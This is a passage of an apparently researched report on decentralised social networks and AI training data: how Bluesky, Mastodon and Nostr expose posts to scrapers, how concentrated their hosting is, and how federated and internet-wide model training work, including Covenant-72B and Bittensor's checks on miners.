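Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr publish most of their users' data, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they give people control over it. X can decide who trains on its users' posts, and Reddit charges AI developers millions of dollars for access. But anyone can subscribe to Bluesky's firehose, so an AI developer could get a copy of everything for the same $153 a month that would help a rival index get started.

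This does end exclusive access. A university laboratory that could never afford Reddit's licence can train on Bluesky posts on the same terms as Google, although Google has far more computing power to do it with. Maya has no more say than she would have on Facebook, and possibly less. Facebook users in Europe can at least send Meta an objection, whereas Maya doesn't know who has copied her posts. Running her own data server wouldn't help, because the relays collect from that too.

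*Graffiti* (2025), which proposes a different design, argues that people on open networks can't keep parts of their lives separate when every app can read everything. For example, Flashes, a photo app built on the AT Protocol, gathers all the images a person has posted on Bluesky into one grid, and suggests a second account to anyone who wants a tidier grid. Because posts are signed, people also can't credibly deny having written something they later regret, even if they delete it.

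In November 2024, many Bluesky users discovered how open the network was. On the 26th, Daniel van Strien, who works for the AI company Hugging Face, published a collection of one million public posts from the firehose for machine learning research, including who had posted each one and when. Yan, who also works in the field, defends the project in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* and notes that its description forbade using the data to build bots, generate fake content or extract personal information.

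Hundreds of people replied angrily, and there were death threats. Van Strien removed the posts within 12 hours and apologised for collecting them without enough transparency or consent. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates the apology to 27 November. Removing the posts made little practical difference. Within about a week, 404 Media found that other people had published several larger collections, including one of almost 300 million posts.

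The posts were already public, but some users had left X because it used their posts to train AI, according to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*. Bluesky had said it would not train AI on users' posts, and some users probably took this to mean that nobody would, though the company could only make that promise for itself. Van Strien was also an unusually easy person to be angry with because he announced what he was doing and gave his name, whereas a company that quietly collected the same posts for a chatbot would have attracted no replies.

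### Asking AI developers to stay away

Bluesky compared itself to an ordinary website, whose owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy certain pages, though programs can ignore it. In March 2025 the company proposed a similar system for people's accounts, called "user intents", which would let people state whether they agree to four uses of their public data: generative AI, bridges to other networks, bulk datasets and public archives. Their choices would cover their data in every app built on the AT Protocol. If someone makes no choice, the setting stays undefined, and people who want the data decide for themselves what that means, according to Fediverse Report.

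Some users thought Bluesky was breaking its word and inviting AI companies in. Jay Graber, then its chief executive, replied that these companies were already collecting public posts from across the web, as Slashdot's *BlueSky Proposes 'New Standard' When Scraping Data for AI Training* reported. The technology writer Molly White also defended the proposal, but noted that it relies on companies choosing to behave well, and some have already ignored robots.txt or used pirated material. She thinks the signals could be a good technical foundation if someone adds a way to enforce them.

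The choices are also rather crude. Aaron Steven White describes someone who would let libraries archive their posts, objects to commercial AI training, and would let academic researchers tune a model on their photos but not pretrain one. Users could not express the last of these preferences under the proposal. A developer who writes as ngerakines wants people to be able to let a chatbot look up their posts without letting anyone train on them. More options would suit people with detailed views, but most people would probably never open the settings page, so the default would matter more than the options.

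Developers have built a demonstration that lets people record their choices and passes them to programs visiting a Bluesky profile on the web. In 2026 they were still discussing the design as a proposal. Even if every app adopted it, the signal would be only a request, so someone reading the firehose could still copy the posts.

On Mastodon, each administrator can write a rule against AI training, but copies of a public post may be on hundreds of other servers with different rules. Administrators can also turn on a setting that stops blocked servers from fetching posts. This gives some protection against a data collector they have identified, but a new collector can use a server that nobody has blocked. Nostr's relays can restrict who connects, but another relay may hold the same posts and let everyone in.

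Solid gives people a chance to refuse before an AI developer sees their data, because its server checks permissions first. That works for Maya's ride log, which she wants to share with one or two apps, but it would do little for her advice on mending a puncture, because she wants strangers to be able to read it.

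## Do people use decentralised services, and do they stay decentralised?

Tens of millions of people have opened accounts on decentralised social networks. Most no longer use them, and a few operators serve most of those who still do. Nostr keeps its posts on many more servers than its competitors do, but most of those servers probably lose money. Bluesky is harder to judge, because one company runs nearly all of it but its design lets people leave.

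### What to count

Suppose three operators hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a network's accounts. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which McCarthy and colleagues applied to links on Reddit and Twitter, adds the squared shares, which gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Another measure is the smallest number of operators that together hold more than half the accounts, which here is two.

Ricci's *Are We Decentralized Yet?* tracks the sum of squares for several networks. It combines all the servers that one company runs, because Bluesky spreads its users over many data servers of its own. It also counts only accounts active in the past month, which makes sense because a forgotten account gives its operator little power. By the thresholds it takes from economics, a network with a sum above 0.25 is highly concentrated.

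The result depends heavily on what we count. Suppose a network has 1,000 servers and a million accounts, with 400,000 accounts on one server and about 600 on each of the others. If every server counts equally, the sum of squared shares is 0.001. If we count accounts on each server, it is 0.16. If the big server and 700 of the small ones rent their computers from the same cloud company, counting accounts by hosting company gives at least 0.67. If everyone finds posts through one company's search index, the figure for search is 1.

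The big server has little effect on the majority test, since it takes 168 operators to pass half of the accounts. The risk of an unfair ban depends on who controls the accounts, and the risk of a sudden outage depends on hosting.

### How many people use these networks

Mastodon belongs to the fediverse, the network of services that exchange messages through ActivityPub. The fediverse also includes Pixelfed, for photos, and PeerTube, for video. The fediverse figures below are from FediDB's *Fediverse Software*, and the number of Bluesky accounts is from bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats*. The number of active Bluesky users is an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb, reported in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*.

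| Network | Accounts | Active in a month | Date of the active figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 48.0 million | 10.4 million (mobile app only) | June 2026 |
| Mastodon | 8.56 million | 672,000 | October 2026 |
| Pixelfed | 1.2 million | 407,000 | October 2026 |
| PeerTube | 594,000 | 37,100 | October 2026 |

Threads, Meta's network for short posts, has more than 147 million daily users, according to *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months* (Rojas, 2026). Similarweb put Bluesky's daily mobile users at around 3 million in July, about a fiftieth as many.

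All these numbers are uncertain. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* found 66.9 million identifiers in Bluesky's central directory, nearly 19 million more than bskycheck's count of accounts. Some presumably belong to deleted accounts or to people who use other services on the same protocol. In one day around the start of December, bskycheck counted 1.43 million active accounts, including 606,041 that posted. The active count is less than half of Similarweb's daily figure, perhaps because Similarweb includes people who open the app and only read. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) warns readers to be very cautious about outside estimates of app use. FediDB counts 1.3 million active users across all fediverse services, but 71,300 of them are on software for running bots.

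Bluesky's active use has clearly fallen since late 2024, although the exact numbers are less certain. Many people left X for Bluesky after the US election of November 2024. Similarweb estimates that Bluesky averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, a fall of about 52%, though the number of accounts kept growing.

Anders_S (2026), in *Bluesky tappar användare*, a post on a Swedish site about open social networks, thinks the fall in Bluesky's active users is natural. Everyone who joins in a rush counts as active at first, and most soon give up, so the number falls once growth slows. This probably explains much of the drop, but the monthly figure for June 2026 was still 27% lower than a year earlier, which seems late for people who had merely tried Bluesky after the election to be leaving.

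After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon gained more than 2 million active users in 31 days, according to *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026). About 1.1 million people were active by the following summer, when restrictions on reading Twitter brought a second, smaller rush. The number has declined slowly since. If FediDB counts in a similar way, Mastodon has lost almost two fifths of its active users since that summer.

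Birchler, who likes Mastodon, doesn't think a network needs hundreds of millions of users to be worthwhile, but is troubled that so few of the people who tried it stayed. According to *Mastodon 5* (Tsai, 2026), another user, Jeff Johnson, isn't sure he wants Mastodon to grow at all. A server for a cycling club can do its job with 500 members. But networks this small can't do much to spread the gains from user data, because most of the data is still elsewhere.

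Threads could make the fediverse both larger and more concentrated. In 2024 Meta began letting Threads users opt in to sharing their public posts with Mastodon servers. If only 1% of Threads' daily users did so, they would outnumber the 1.3 million active users that FediDB counts on the whole fediverse. Mastodon's users could then reach many more people, but Meta would host most of the network.

### Mastodon's servers and their hosts

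In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) followed 4,328 servers, nearly all running Mastodon, for 15 months up to July 2018. They report almost half of users on 10% of the servers in their summary, but 90.6% on the largest 5% in their detailed analysis. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but even the lower one means a small minority of administrators set the rules for a large share of users.

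The servers ran on 351 hosting networks, but the three largest held 62% of users. Amazon hosted only 6% of the servers but more than 30% of the users. Administrators had chosen cheap, familiar companies without any coordination. When Raman and colleagues simulated the loss of the five networks that hosted the most servers, the largest group of servers that could still reach one another shrank by about half.

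More than 85% of the servers also got their security certificates, which browsers need for a safe connection, from the same free provider. On 23 July 2018, 105 servers went offline because their certificates had expired. The average server was down about 11% of the time, compared with 1.25% for Twitter in 2007, when it was notorious for outages.

These figures describe a much younger network, with 41% of its users on servers in Japan. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) traced a sample of the people who joined in the later rush from Twitter. They were spread over 2,879 servers, but nearly 96% had joined the largest quarter. That quarter is about 720 servers, so the newcomers were less concentrated than the 96% figure suggests. A stronger sign of concentration is that mastodon.social, run by Mastodon's own developers, received more of them than any other server. People who had a server to themselves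 posted more than twice as much as people on the bigger servers, probably because only enthusiasts set up their own.

### One company at the centre of Bluesky

*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) used the public records of 5.5 million Bluesky users, collected in spring 2024. The names of 98.9% of accounts ended in bsky.social, a domain owned by the company Bluesky. The company also ran the default data servers, the main relay, the identity directory and the only application view.

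Outsiders were much more active in the parts that were cheap to run. Balduf and colleagues gathered posts from 40,398 feed generators. Independent labelers issued 88.7% of all moderation labels in April 2024, weeks after the company first allowed them, but they had less power than the company's own labeler. The busiest independent labeler mostly marked images that lacked a written description. Only the company's labeler could remove a post or an account from the network, and users could not unsubscribe from it. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that the company's basic moderation still applies across the network.

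More people now have accounts on independent hosts, but they are still few. According to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026), 4,357 of the 138,076 new accounts created from 9 to 15 November 2026 were on an independent host. If Bluesky hosted all the rest, its share of new accounts was about 97%, and the sum of squared shares was roughly 0.94. Eurosky, a European host, had 40,302 accounts, which would be only 1.5% of the 2.74 million accounts active that week even if all of them were in use.

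Anders_S points out that existing users are also moving to Eurosky, Blacksky, Northsky and W Social. These moves reduce the number of people on the company's servers without shrinking the network. Ricci's tracker reads several relays, so more than one exists, but it doesn't show who runs them or how many people depend on each. The number of independent data servers is a poor guide to independence, because somebody on Eurosky may still see every post through the company's application view.

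### Nostr's many copies

For *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected 17.8 million posts from 712 relays in the second half of 2023. The busiest relay held 73% of the posts, but the average post was on 34.6 relays, so the same posts were also available from many others. On Mastodon, the administrator of a server with 73% of the posts could cut off most of the network's conversation.

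The usual measures of concentration don't work here, because the relays' shares add up to far more than 100%. Wei and Tyson instead simulated removing relays and counted the posts that survived. More than 90% survived the loss of the 30 relays with the most posts, and 71% survived the loss of the top 50. Over 80% survived the loss of the ten largest hosting networks, while the figure they cite for Mastodon in the same test is less than 10%. That comparison is a little harsh on Mastodon, because its servers also hold copies of posts that their users receive. Raman and colleagues estimated that losing the three largest hosts would remove 70% of posts if servers kept no lasting, searchable copies, but only 11.4% if they did.

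Nostr achieves this resilience inefficiently. About 98% of downloads fetched a post the user's app already had. Wei and Tyson calculate that limiting each post to 20 relays would remove 62% of the copies without reducing availability in their simulated failures.

Money is a more serious problem. Of the 712 relays, 625 were free, and Wei and Tyson estimate that donations failed to cover the costs of 95% of these. Their cost estimates are rough because they are based on the price of hosting a Mastodon server of similar size. Still, 132 relays went offline for more than a week and had not returned by the end of the study. Most medium-sized relays that charged an entry fee could cover their costs. Fees might therefore keep the network spread out, but they also give newcomers a reason to go elsewhere.

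### How one count hid the cloud

IPFS is a peer-to-peer file system that many blockchain projects use for storage. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) found that less than 2.3% of the network's computers were in commercial data centres. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) found that almost 80% of the servers at the network's core were in such data centres, including 51.9% hosted by three cloud companies.

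They attribute the contradiction largely to the method of counting. Suppose ten computers are online at any moment, eight in the cloud and two in people's homes. The cloud machines keep the same internet addresses, while the home machines get new ones every day. After 100 days, a researcher who counts addresses has seen 8 in the cloud and 200 in homes, and concludes that the cloud hosts about 4% of the network. A researcher who averages the daily counts of machines online gets 80%.

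Balduf and colleagues found about 26,000 computers in an average snapshot but more than 86,000 addresses over five weeks. Nearly 95% of the content was on at least one cloud machine, though some of it was presumably also on home computers and would remain available if the cloud companies withdrew.

### Why networks drift back towards a few operators

Decentralised systems often recentralise, and a 2024 talk at Berkeley on their history was titled *Decentralized Systems Aren't*. Defaults are one cause. A new Bluesky user gets a free name on the company's domain without having to know what a data server is. Even Nostr's apps come with a list of relays, which may help explain how one relay came to hold 73% of posts. The search experiment with Bing showed that people can stick with a default for a long time even when changing it takes almost no effort.

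Running a server also takes ongoing work. In October 2026, according to Fediverse Report, volunteer administrators rushed to protect their servers from a security flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, and some servers, including Bonn.social, temporarily shut down. At about the same time, spammers took over many accounts on another server, TechHub. Its administrators could not simply ban all the accounts, because they belonged to real users. People who want a reliable social network therefore have a good reason to pick a large server with paid staff.

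Companies also bear this cost. When Bluesky had nearly 5 million users, around half of its staff, or at most 20 people, worked on support or moderation (Fortune, 2024). An independent host could save money by using Bluesky's moderation labels, but would then depend on Bluesky for moderation.

Indexing a whole network costs even more, and opening one part of a network can make another part harder to copy. For example, Bluesky's application view has to store the labels from every labeler, so each new labeler makes a rival application view a little more expensive to run.

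*Nature's many attempts to evolve a Nostr* gives a mathematical reason why large hubs form. If each of n servers has to contact all the others, there are n × (n − 1) connections, or about 76 million for Mastodon's 8,699 servers. This overstates the problem, since a Mastodon server contacts another only when their users interact. The essay's point about traffic seems stronger. A post that suddenly becomes popular can knock a small server offline, and people then prefer servers that stay up.

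People also join networks where their friends or customers are. This mostly affects which network they choose. Someone on a small Mastodon server can still follow friends on a big one, but can't easily follow friends who are only on X. Birchler quotes the writer M.G. Siegler, who says that journalists including Casey Newton and Federico Viticci sheepishly returned to X because their businesses more or less required it.

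### What Narayanan and colleagues got right in 2012

Narayanan and colleagues listed many of these obstacles in 2012, when the fediverse barely existed. They called an attempt to build a decentralised Facebook "futile" and thought short public posts were a more attainable goal. Plain text avoids most disputes about formatting, and public posts need no shared system of permissions. Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr all focus mainly on short public posts, and Mastodon has about half of the fediverse's active users. Pixelfed suggests that photos can work too, but PeerTube's audience is tiny compared with YouTube's.

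Their warning about search and spam detection has also largely held up, since Bluesky's solution was to build a view of everyone's data. Their advice to check whether anyone has a financial reason to perform each role looks sound too, since many of Nostr's relays depend on their owners' generosity.

They also claimed that people rarely choose a product for its privacy alone. The two big rushes fit this fairly well, because they followed a change of owner at Twitter and a US election. Anger at an owner brings people in quickly but gives them little reason to stay once it fades.

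Other parts apply less well today. Narayanan and colleagues expected the need to install software to put people off, but anyone can now join Mastodon or Bluesky from a phone in a few minutes. This is easy because somebody else runs the server, an arrangement that has also encouraged concentration. Narayanan and colleagues also doubted that different programs would work together in practice, and at the time only one service for federated short posts had many users. FediDB now lists 522 projects that use ActivityPub. However, Bluesky and Nostr use their own protocols, so the old complaint about too many competing standards still applies.

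Their broadest claim was that few people had adopted decentralised designs. Many people now use them, but the number is still small compared with Threads.

### Does the right to leave discipline the largest operator?

Defenders of Bluesky argue that counting accounts is the wrong way to judge whether it is decentralised. Kleppmann and colleagues wanted every part of the system to have several providers, with an easy way to switch between them. Bluesky's defenders call this option "credible exit" and say it forces the largest provider to treat users well even if almost nobody switches.

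Suppose someone values the contacts they would lose by leaving X at $40 a year, and the trouble of moving a Bluesky account at $2. X's owner can make the service up to $40 worse before this person leaves, but Bluesky's owner can make it only $2 worse. Even if neither company loses the user, the Bluesky user gets a better deal. Low numbers on independent hosts are therefore weak evidence against the claim that being able to leave protects users. People may be content where they are, or may never have heard of the alternative.

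The threat of users leaving only restrains a company if enough of them would go. If Bluesky earned $10 a year per user and could raise this to $13 by filling the app with adverts, it would increase its revenue unless more than 23% of users left. Losing a few thousand enthusiasts would not worry the company. They might matter more if they wrote most of the posts that others came to read, or if they built a rival service that everyone else could join later.

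Lemmer-Webber (2024), in *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization*, considers credible exit a worthwhile goal but doesn't think it amounts to decentralisation by itself. She is a co-author of ActivityPub and was replying to Bryan Newbold, a Bluesky engineer, after questioning how decentralised the network was. She objects that being free to leave is worth less if the only alternative is another large company. That seems right for someone who wants a say in how a service is run, but two companies competing for the same users could still limit each other's prices and advertising.

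The company also controls parts of the system that people still rely on after they leave. *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power* identifies two choke points, the company's development of the protocol and its running of the central identity directory. The article argues that it helps to have these in the open, where people can discuss who should control them, and says the company is working to hand the directory to another organisation. Until it does, people who leave will still depend on the company. The company could also make leaving harder while keeping the system open, for example by adding popular features that work only on its own servers.

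An experiment like the one with Bing could measure how easy it is to leave Bluesky. Researchers would offer a random group of users a small payment to move to an independent host for a month, then record how many managed it, what stopped working and how many stayed there afterwards. They could also test whether the threat of users leaving changes the company's behaviour. If bskycheck's weekly figures showed a jump in moves to other hosts after an unpopular decision, and the company then reversed it, that would support the defence. The comparison should include unpopular decisions at X and Threads, because companies sometimes back down even when their users have no other host to move to.

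A more demanding test would be a shutdown drill, in which volunteers spend a week using Bluesky with the company's data servers, relay, application view and directory all blocked, and see what they can still do. A drill with a few hundred people could show whether they can manage without the company, but not whether the new hosts could cope with a sudden influx of users. To take in everyone who was active in that week of November, Eurosky would need to grow to about 68 times its present size.

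## Can models be trained without gathering data or computing power in one place?

Developers can train a model on data that never leaves people's phones, and they can train one using computers scattered across a continent. Both methods work, with some loss of accuracy or speed or some added expense, but neither determines who owns the finished model. They also solve different problems. A company with a huge data centre may use the first to leave private messages where they are, while a group training on public web pages may use the second because it needs more chips than any member owns.

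### Averaging what each device has learned

Federated learning is the usual way to train on data that stays where it is. Google introduced it in 2017. In its basic form, federated averaging, a coordinator repeats the same round many times:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to a selection of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. Each device sends back its new parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of examples it used.
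4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and starts the next round from the result.

Suppose two clinics train a model that has a single parameter. The first clinic has 100 examples and ends the round at 2.0, while the second has 300 examples and ends at 1.0. The new value is

(100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0) / 400 = 1.25.

A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the coordinator averages each one this way. If the clinics treat very different patients, the average of 1.25 may suit neither. *A Comprehensive Review on Understanding the Decentralized and Collaborative Approach* (Saif, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists such differences between devices as a common cause of poor performance. One remedy is for each device to adjust the finished model to its own data.

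### What the updates give away

The clinics' records stay at the clinics, but the updates the clinics send can reveal what the records contain. In a spam filter with one parameter for each word, training on an email changes only the parameters for the words in that email. If a phone's update changes the parameter for "chemotherapy", the coordinator knows that the word was in the owner's mail. Larger models don't have a separate parameter for each word, but to reconstruct the data, an attacker who has the model can invent an example, calculate the update it would cause, and adjust the example until that update matches the real one. This works best when the update comes from only a few examples.

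Secure aggregation hides the separate updates from the coordinator. In the example, the first clinic would report 200 (its 100 examples times 2.0) and the second 300. If they first agree on a secret random number, say 57, the first can add it and the second can subtract it. The coordinator then receives 257 and 243, which are meaningless separately but still add up to 500. Dividing by 400 gives 1.25, as before.

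The masks cancel out, so secure aggregation loses practically no accuracy. It takes extra time, though, because every pair of participants needs a secret number. A thousand phones form 499,500 pairs, but ten separate groups of 100 form only 49,500. Nash (2024), in *Decentralized Intelligence Network (DIN)*, describes a system by Keith Bonawitz and co-authors that groups phones this way and then adds up the groups' totals. The system can handle up to 10,000 active devices at once.

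The total can still reveal what one participant contributed. If there are only two clinics, the first can subtract its own 200 from the total to get the second's 300. A finished model may also repeat a rare phrase that only one person typed. Differential privacy deals with both problems by limiting how much any one person's data can change the model and then adding random noise, so that the result would have been nearly as likely without that person's data.

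The noise reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. Suppose each phone can change the sum of the updates by at most 1, and the coordinator adds noise with a typical size of 20. If 40,000 phones take part, the noise shifts the average by about 0.0005, which hardly matters. With 400 phones, it shifts the average by about 0.05, which could hide what the phones had learned. The limit on each person's influence also makes it harder to learn things that appear in few people's data, such as the vocabulary of a small language, so federated learning has its own version of the rare-query problem.

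### Private data and a company's model

Google uses federated learning to improve word suggestions on Gboard, its phone keyboard. The typing data used for this training stays on people's phones, and they get better suggestions. Google gets the model and decides what to train, which phones take part and where to use the result.

Keeping messages on users' phones improves privacy but does little to spread the value of the data. A rival keyboard gets no model updates from Google's users, so if more phones lead to noticeably better suggestions, Google can benefit from a data feedback loop without collecting any messages. Its advantage may even be harder to share than a search engine's, because there is no central log of messages to copy.

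Nash argues that most federated systems serve a single provider in this way. His proposal, which is still theoretical, would keep each person's data in a personal data store and use a public blockchain to coordinate training and pay contributors. Randomly chosen evaluators, perhaps ten for every 100 participants, would judge the updates. Nash sets three conditions for people to be in control: no authority may take over their data, decide who can train on it, or decide who gets paid. These conditions would give contributors much more say than Gboard's users have, but they don't include a share in the model.

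Participants can agree on better terms in advance. For example, ten hospitals could sign a contract that lets all of them use a skin cancer detection model they train together. They would use the same training method as Google and change only the contract.

### Why scattered computers can't talk often

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and combine their results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 GB, and sending it once over a 100 Mbit/s line takes about 27 minutes. If training needed 100,000 steps, sending alone would take five years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that this would take 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed.

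DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and co-authors published in 2023, gets around this by making the computers exchange results rarely:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains alone for up to 500 inner steps on its own share of the text.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends this change to the others.
4. In the outer step, every site averages the changes and applies the result to the copy it started from, so that all the sites have the same model again.

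Suppose a parameter starts at 3.0, and two sites move it to 2.0 and 1.0. The changes are −1.0 and −2.0, which average −1.5. An outer step that applies the full average change gives 1.5, the same result as federated averaging with equal weights. A smaller outer step that applies 65% of the average change gives about 2.0.

Exchanging updates only once every 500 inner steps cuts the five years of sending to less than four days. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and this hurts training more as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

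Developers also compress the updates that computers send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 for its position, so the 64 together take 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at the usual 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much. Each computer keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes are eventually sent too.

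### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B is the largest model trained over the internet on a substantial amount of text. The company Covenant AI organised the run, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 in each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

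Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as ordinary internet lines, with downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s. But their compression figures imply that downloading 19 other participants' updates at that speed would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds therefore probably required much faster connections, perhaps a separate 500 Mbit/s line for each of a participant's eight chips.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier training runs over the internet, by Prime Intellect and Nous Research, and with two models trained in ordinary data centres. Only approved participants could join the earlier runs. The computing column assumes six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text.

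| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (× 10²³) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience (Nous Research), first run | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
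| K2 (LLM360) | In a data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | In a data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two data-centre models while using less computing, which is impressive for a run that strangers could join and leave at will. The comparison somewhat favours Covenant, though, because Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and developers have since become much better at selecting text. Covenant's training also ended with a batch of higher-quality material, more than a quarter of it instructions. The result shows that training over the internet did not ruin the model, but measuring how much quality was lost would require training the same model on the same text in a data centre, which nobody has done.

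After further tuning, Covenant-72B's chat version followed instructions better than K2's (64.7% against 45.5% on one test) but did worse on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%). Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

The leading companies are far ahead in scale. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B is within the range it used for that comparison. Computing for internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading models, which would close the gap in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to find an enormous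 number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model of about GPT-4's size in 100 days. Bitcoin runs on about $30 billion of equipment, so tokens can attract hardware on a large scale, but the biggest platforms spend far more than that on data centres.

The Decentralization Research Center's October 2026 report *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, based partly on 36 interviews, also finds that chip manufacturing and training at the largest scale remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. It argues that these alternatives don't need to match the leading models to be useful.

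Donated computing can also support a larger training run than a network of volunteers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training it takes about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B. The foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing. Although the project relied on one donor, its work is open to outsiders because Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes.

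Scattered computers are better suited to tuning a model than to pretraining one. In reinforcement learning, most of the computers only have to generate answers, and they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model while they wait for the latest one. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to generate answers and improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company returned to centralised training.

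### Splitting the model among smaller machines

Anyone could join the Covenant run in principle, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, point out that methods of this kind still train the entire model on every participant's machines, which is why the chips have to be this powerful.

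The alternative is to split the model so that each computer holds only a few of its layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next computer. Pluralis used its own software to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way, on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Far more people could take part than in Covenant, but the model was about a tenth of the size.

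Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, has tested a split model with 100 billion parameters in a run called Orion. It used 48 rented chips, each costing about $1.25 an hour, in five US data centres. The computers have to pass on results constantly, so Macrocosmos compressed each package from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. Training ran at about 65% of the speed that Cruz would expect from chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At its speed of about 9,000 tokens a second, matching Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken nearly four years. Orion tested the training system and did not produce a useful model. Outsiders could not join, though Macrocosmos plans to let them join later runs.

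Cruz also argues that this approach is cheaper, since a full copy of Orion costs $20 an hour to run, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant. But a Covenant participant has much faster chips, and the two projects' own figures suggest that, after allowing for model size, a dollar bought about the same amount of training in each. Splitting the model therefore reduces the cost of joining, but it does not clearly reduce the cost of training. Allen and colleagues complain that developers have mostly shown that decentralised training is feasible, without rigorously comparing its cost with that of central training.

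### Paying strangers and checking their work

Covenant and Macrocosmos both built their systems on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work with a token called TAO. Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one task, such as training language models or generating images, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). A subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The network creates new tokens and gives 41% of a subnet's share to its miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner.

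Issuing these new tokens reduces existing holders' share of the network, so investors can pay for a training run even if the model has no customers. That can get a project started, but miners' earnings then depend on the token's price.

A network that pays strangers also attracts cheats. When Macrocosmos opened an earlier 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately, partly because of attacks. A miner might submit random numbers, copy someone else's update or deliberately damage the model.

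Covenant's validator used a system called Gauntlet to test whether a miner's update helps the model. Gauntlet measures how badly the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying the update. It also compares how much the update helps with text assigned to the miner and with other text. An honest miner's update should help more with the assigned text, so a miner whose update helps more with other text gets a negative score. Gauntlet then selects the best updates, up to 20 a round, and scales down unusually large ones so that no miner can dominate the average.

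These checks leave a lot of work unused. On average, 24 miners submitted updates in each round but Gauntlet accepted only 17, partly because the organisers wanted spare participants to replace anyone who dropped out. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* reported that the validator sometimes ran out of memory early in the run, which could put miners out of sync. An update could also improve predictions on the sample while planting a flaw that the sample did not reveal.

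Stronger checks exist, but they fit machine learning badly. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, compare three:

- A computer can attach a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly. Producing the proof can take more work than the calculation itself.
- The network can accept a result unless someone disputes it, and then narrow the dispute down to a single step that it can check cheaply. This can take days, and honest computers may disagree anyway because they round numbers slightly differently.
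- Several computers can do the same work and compare answers. This wastes computing and fails if most of them are dishonest.

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues suggest designing payments so that cheats who want the reward have a reason to keep their answers close to the truth, even when they are the majority. This might work well on a token network, where most cheats presumably want money, but it would not stop someone who wanted to wreck the model.

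### Who controls the token network?

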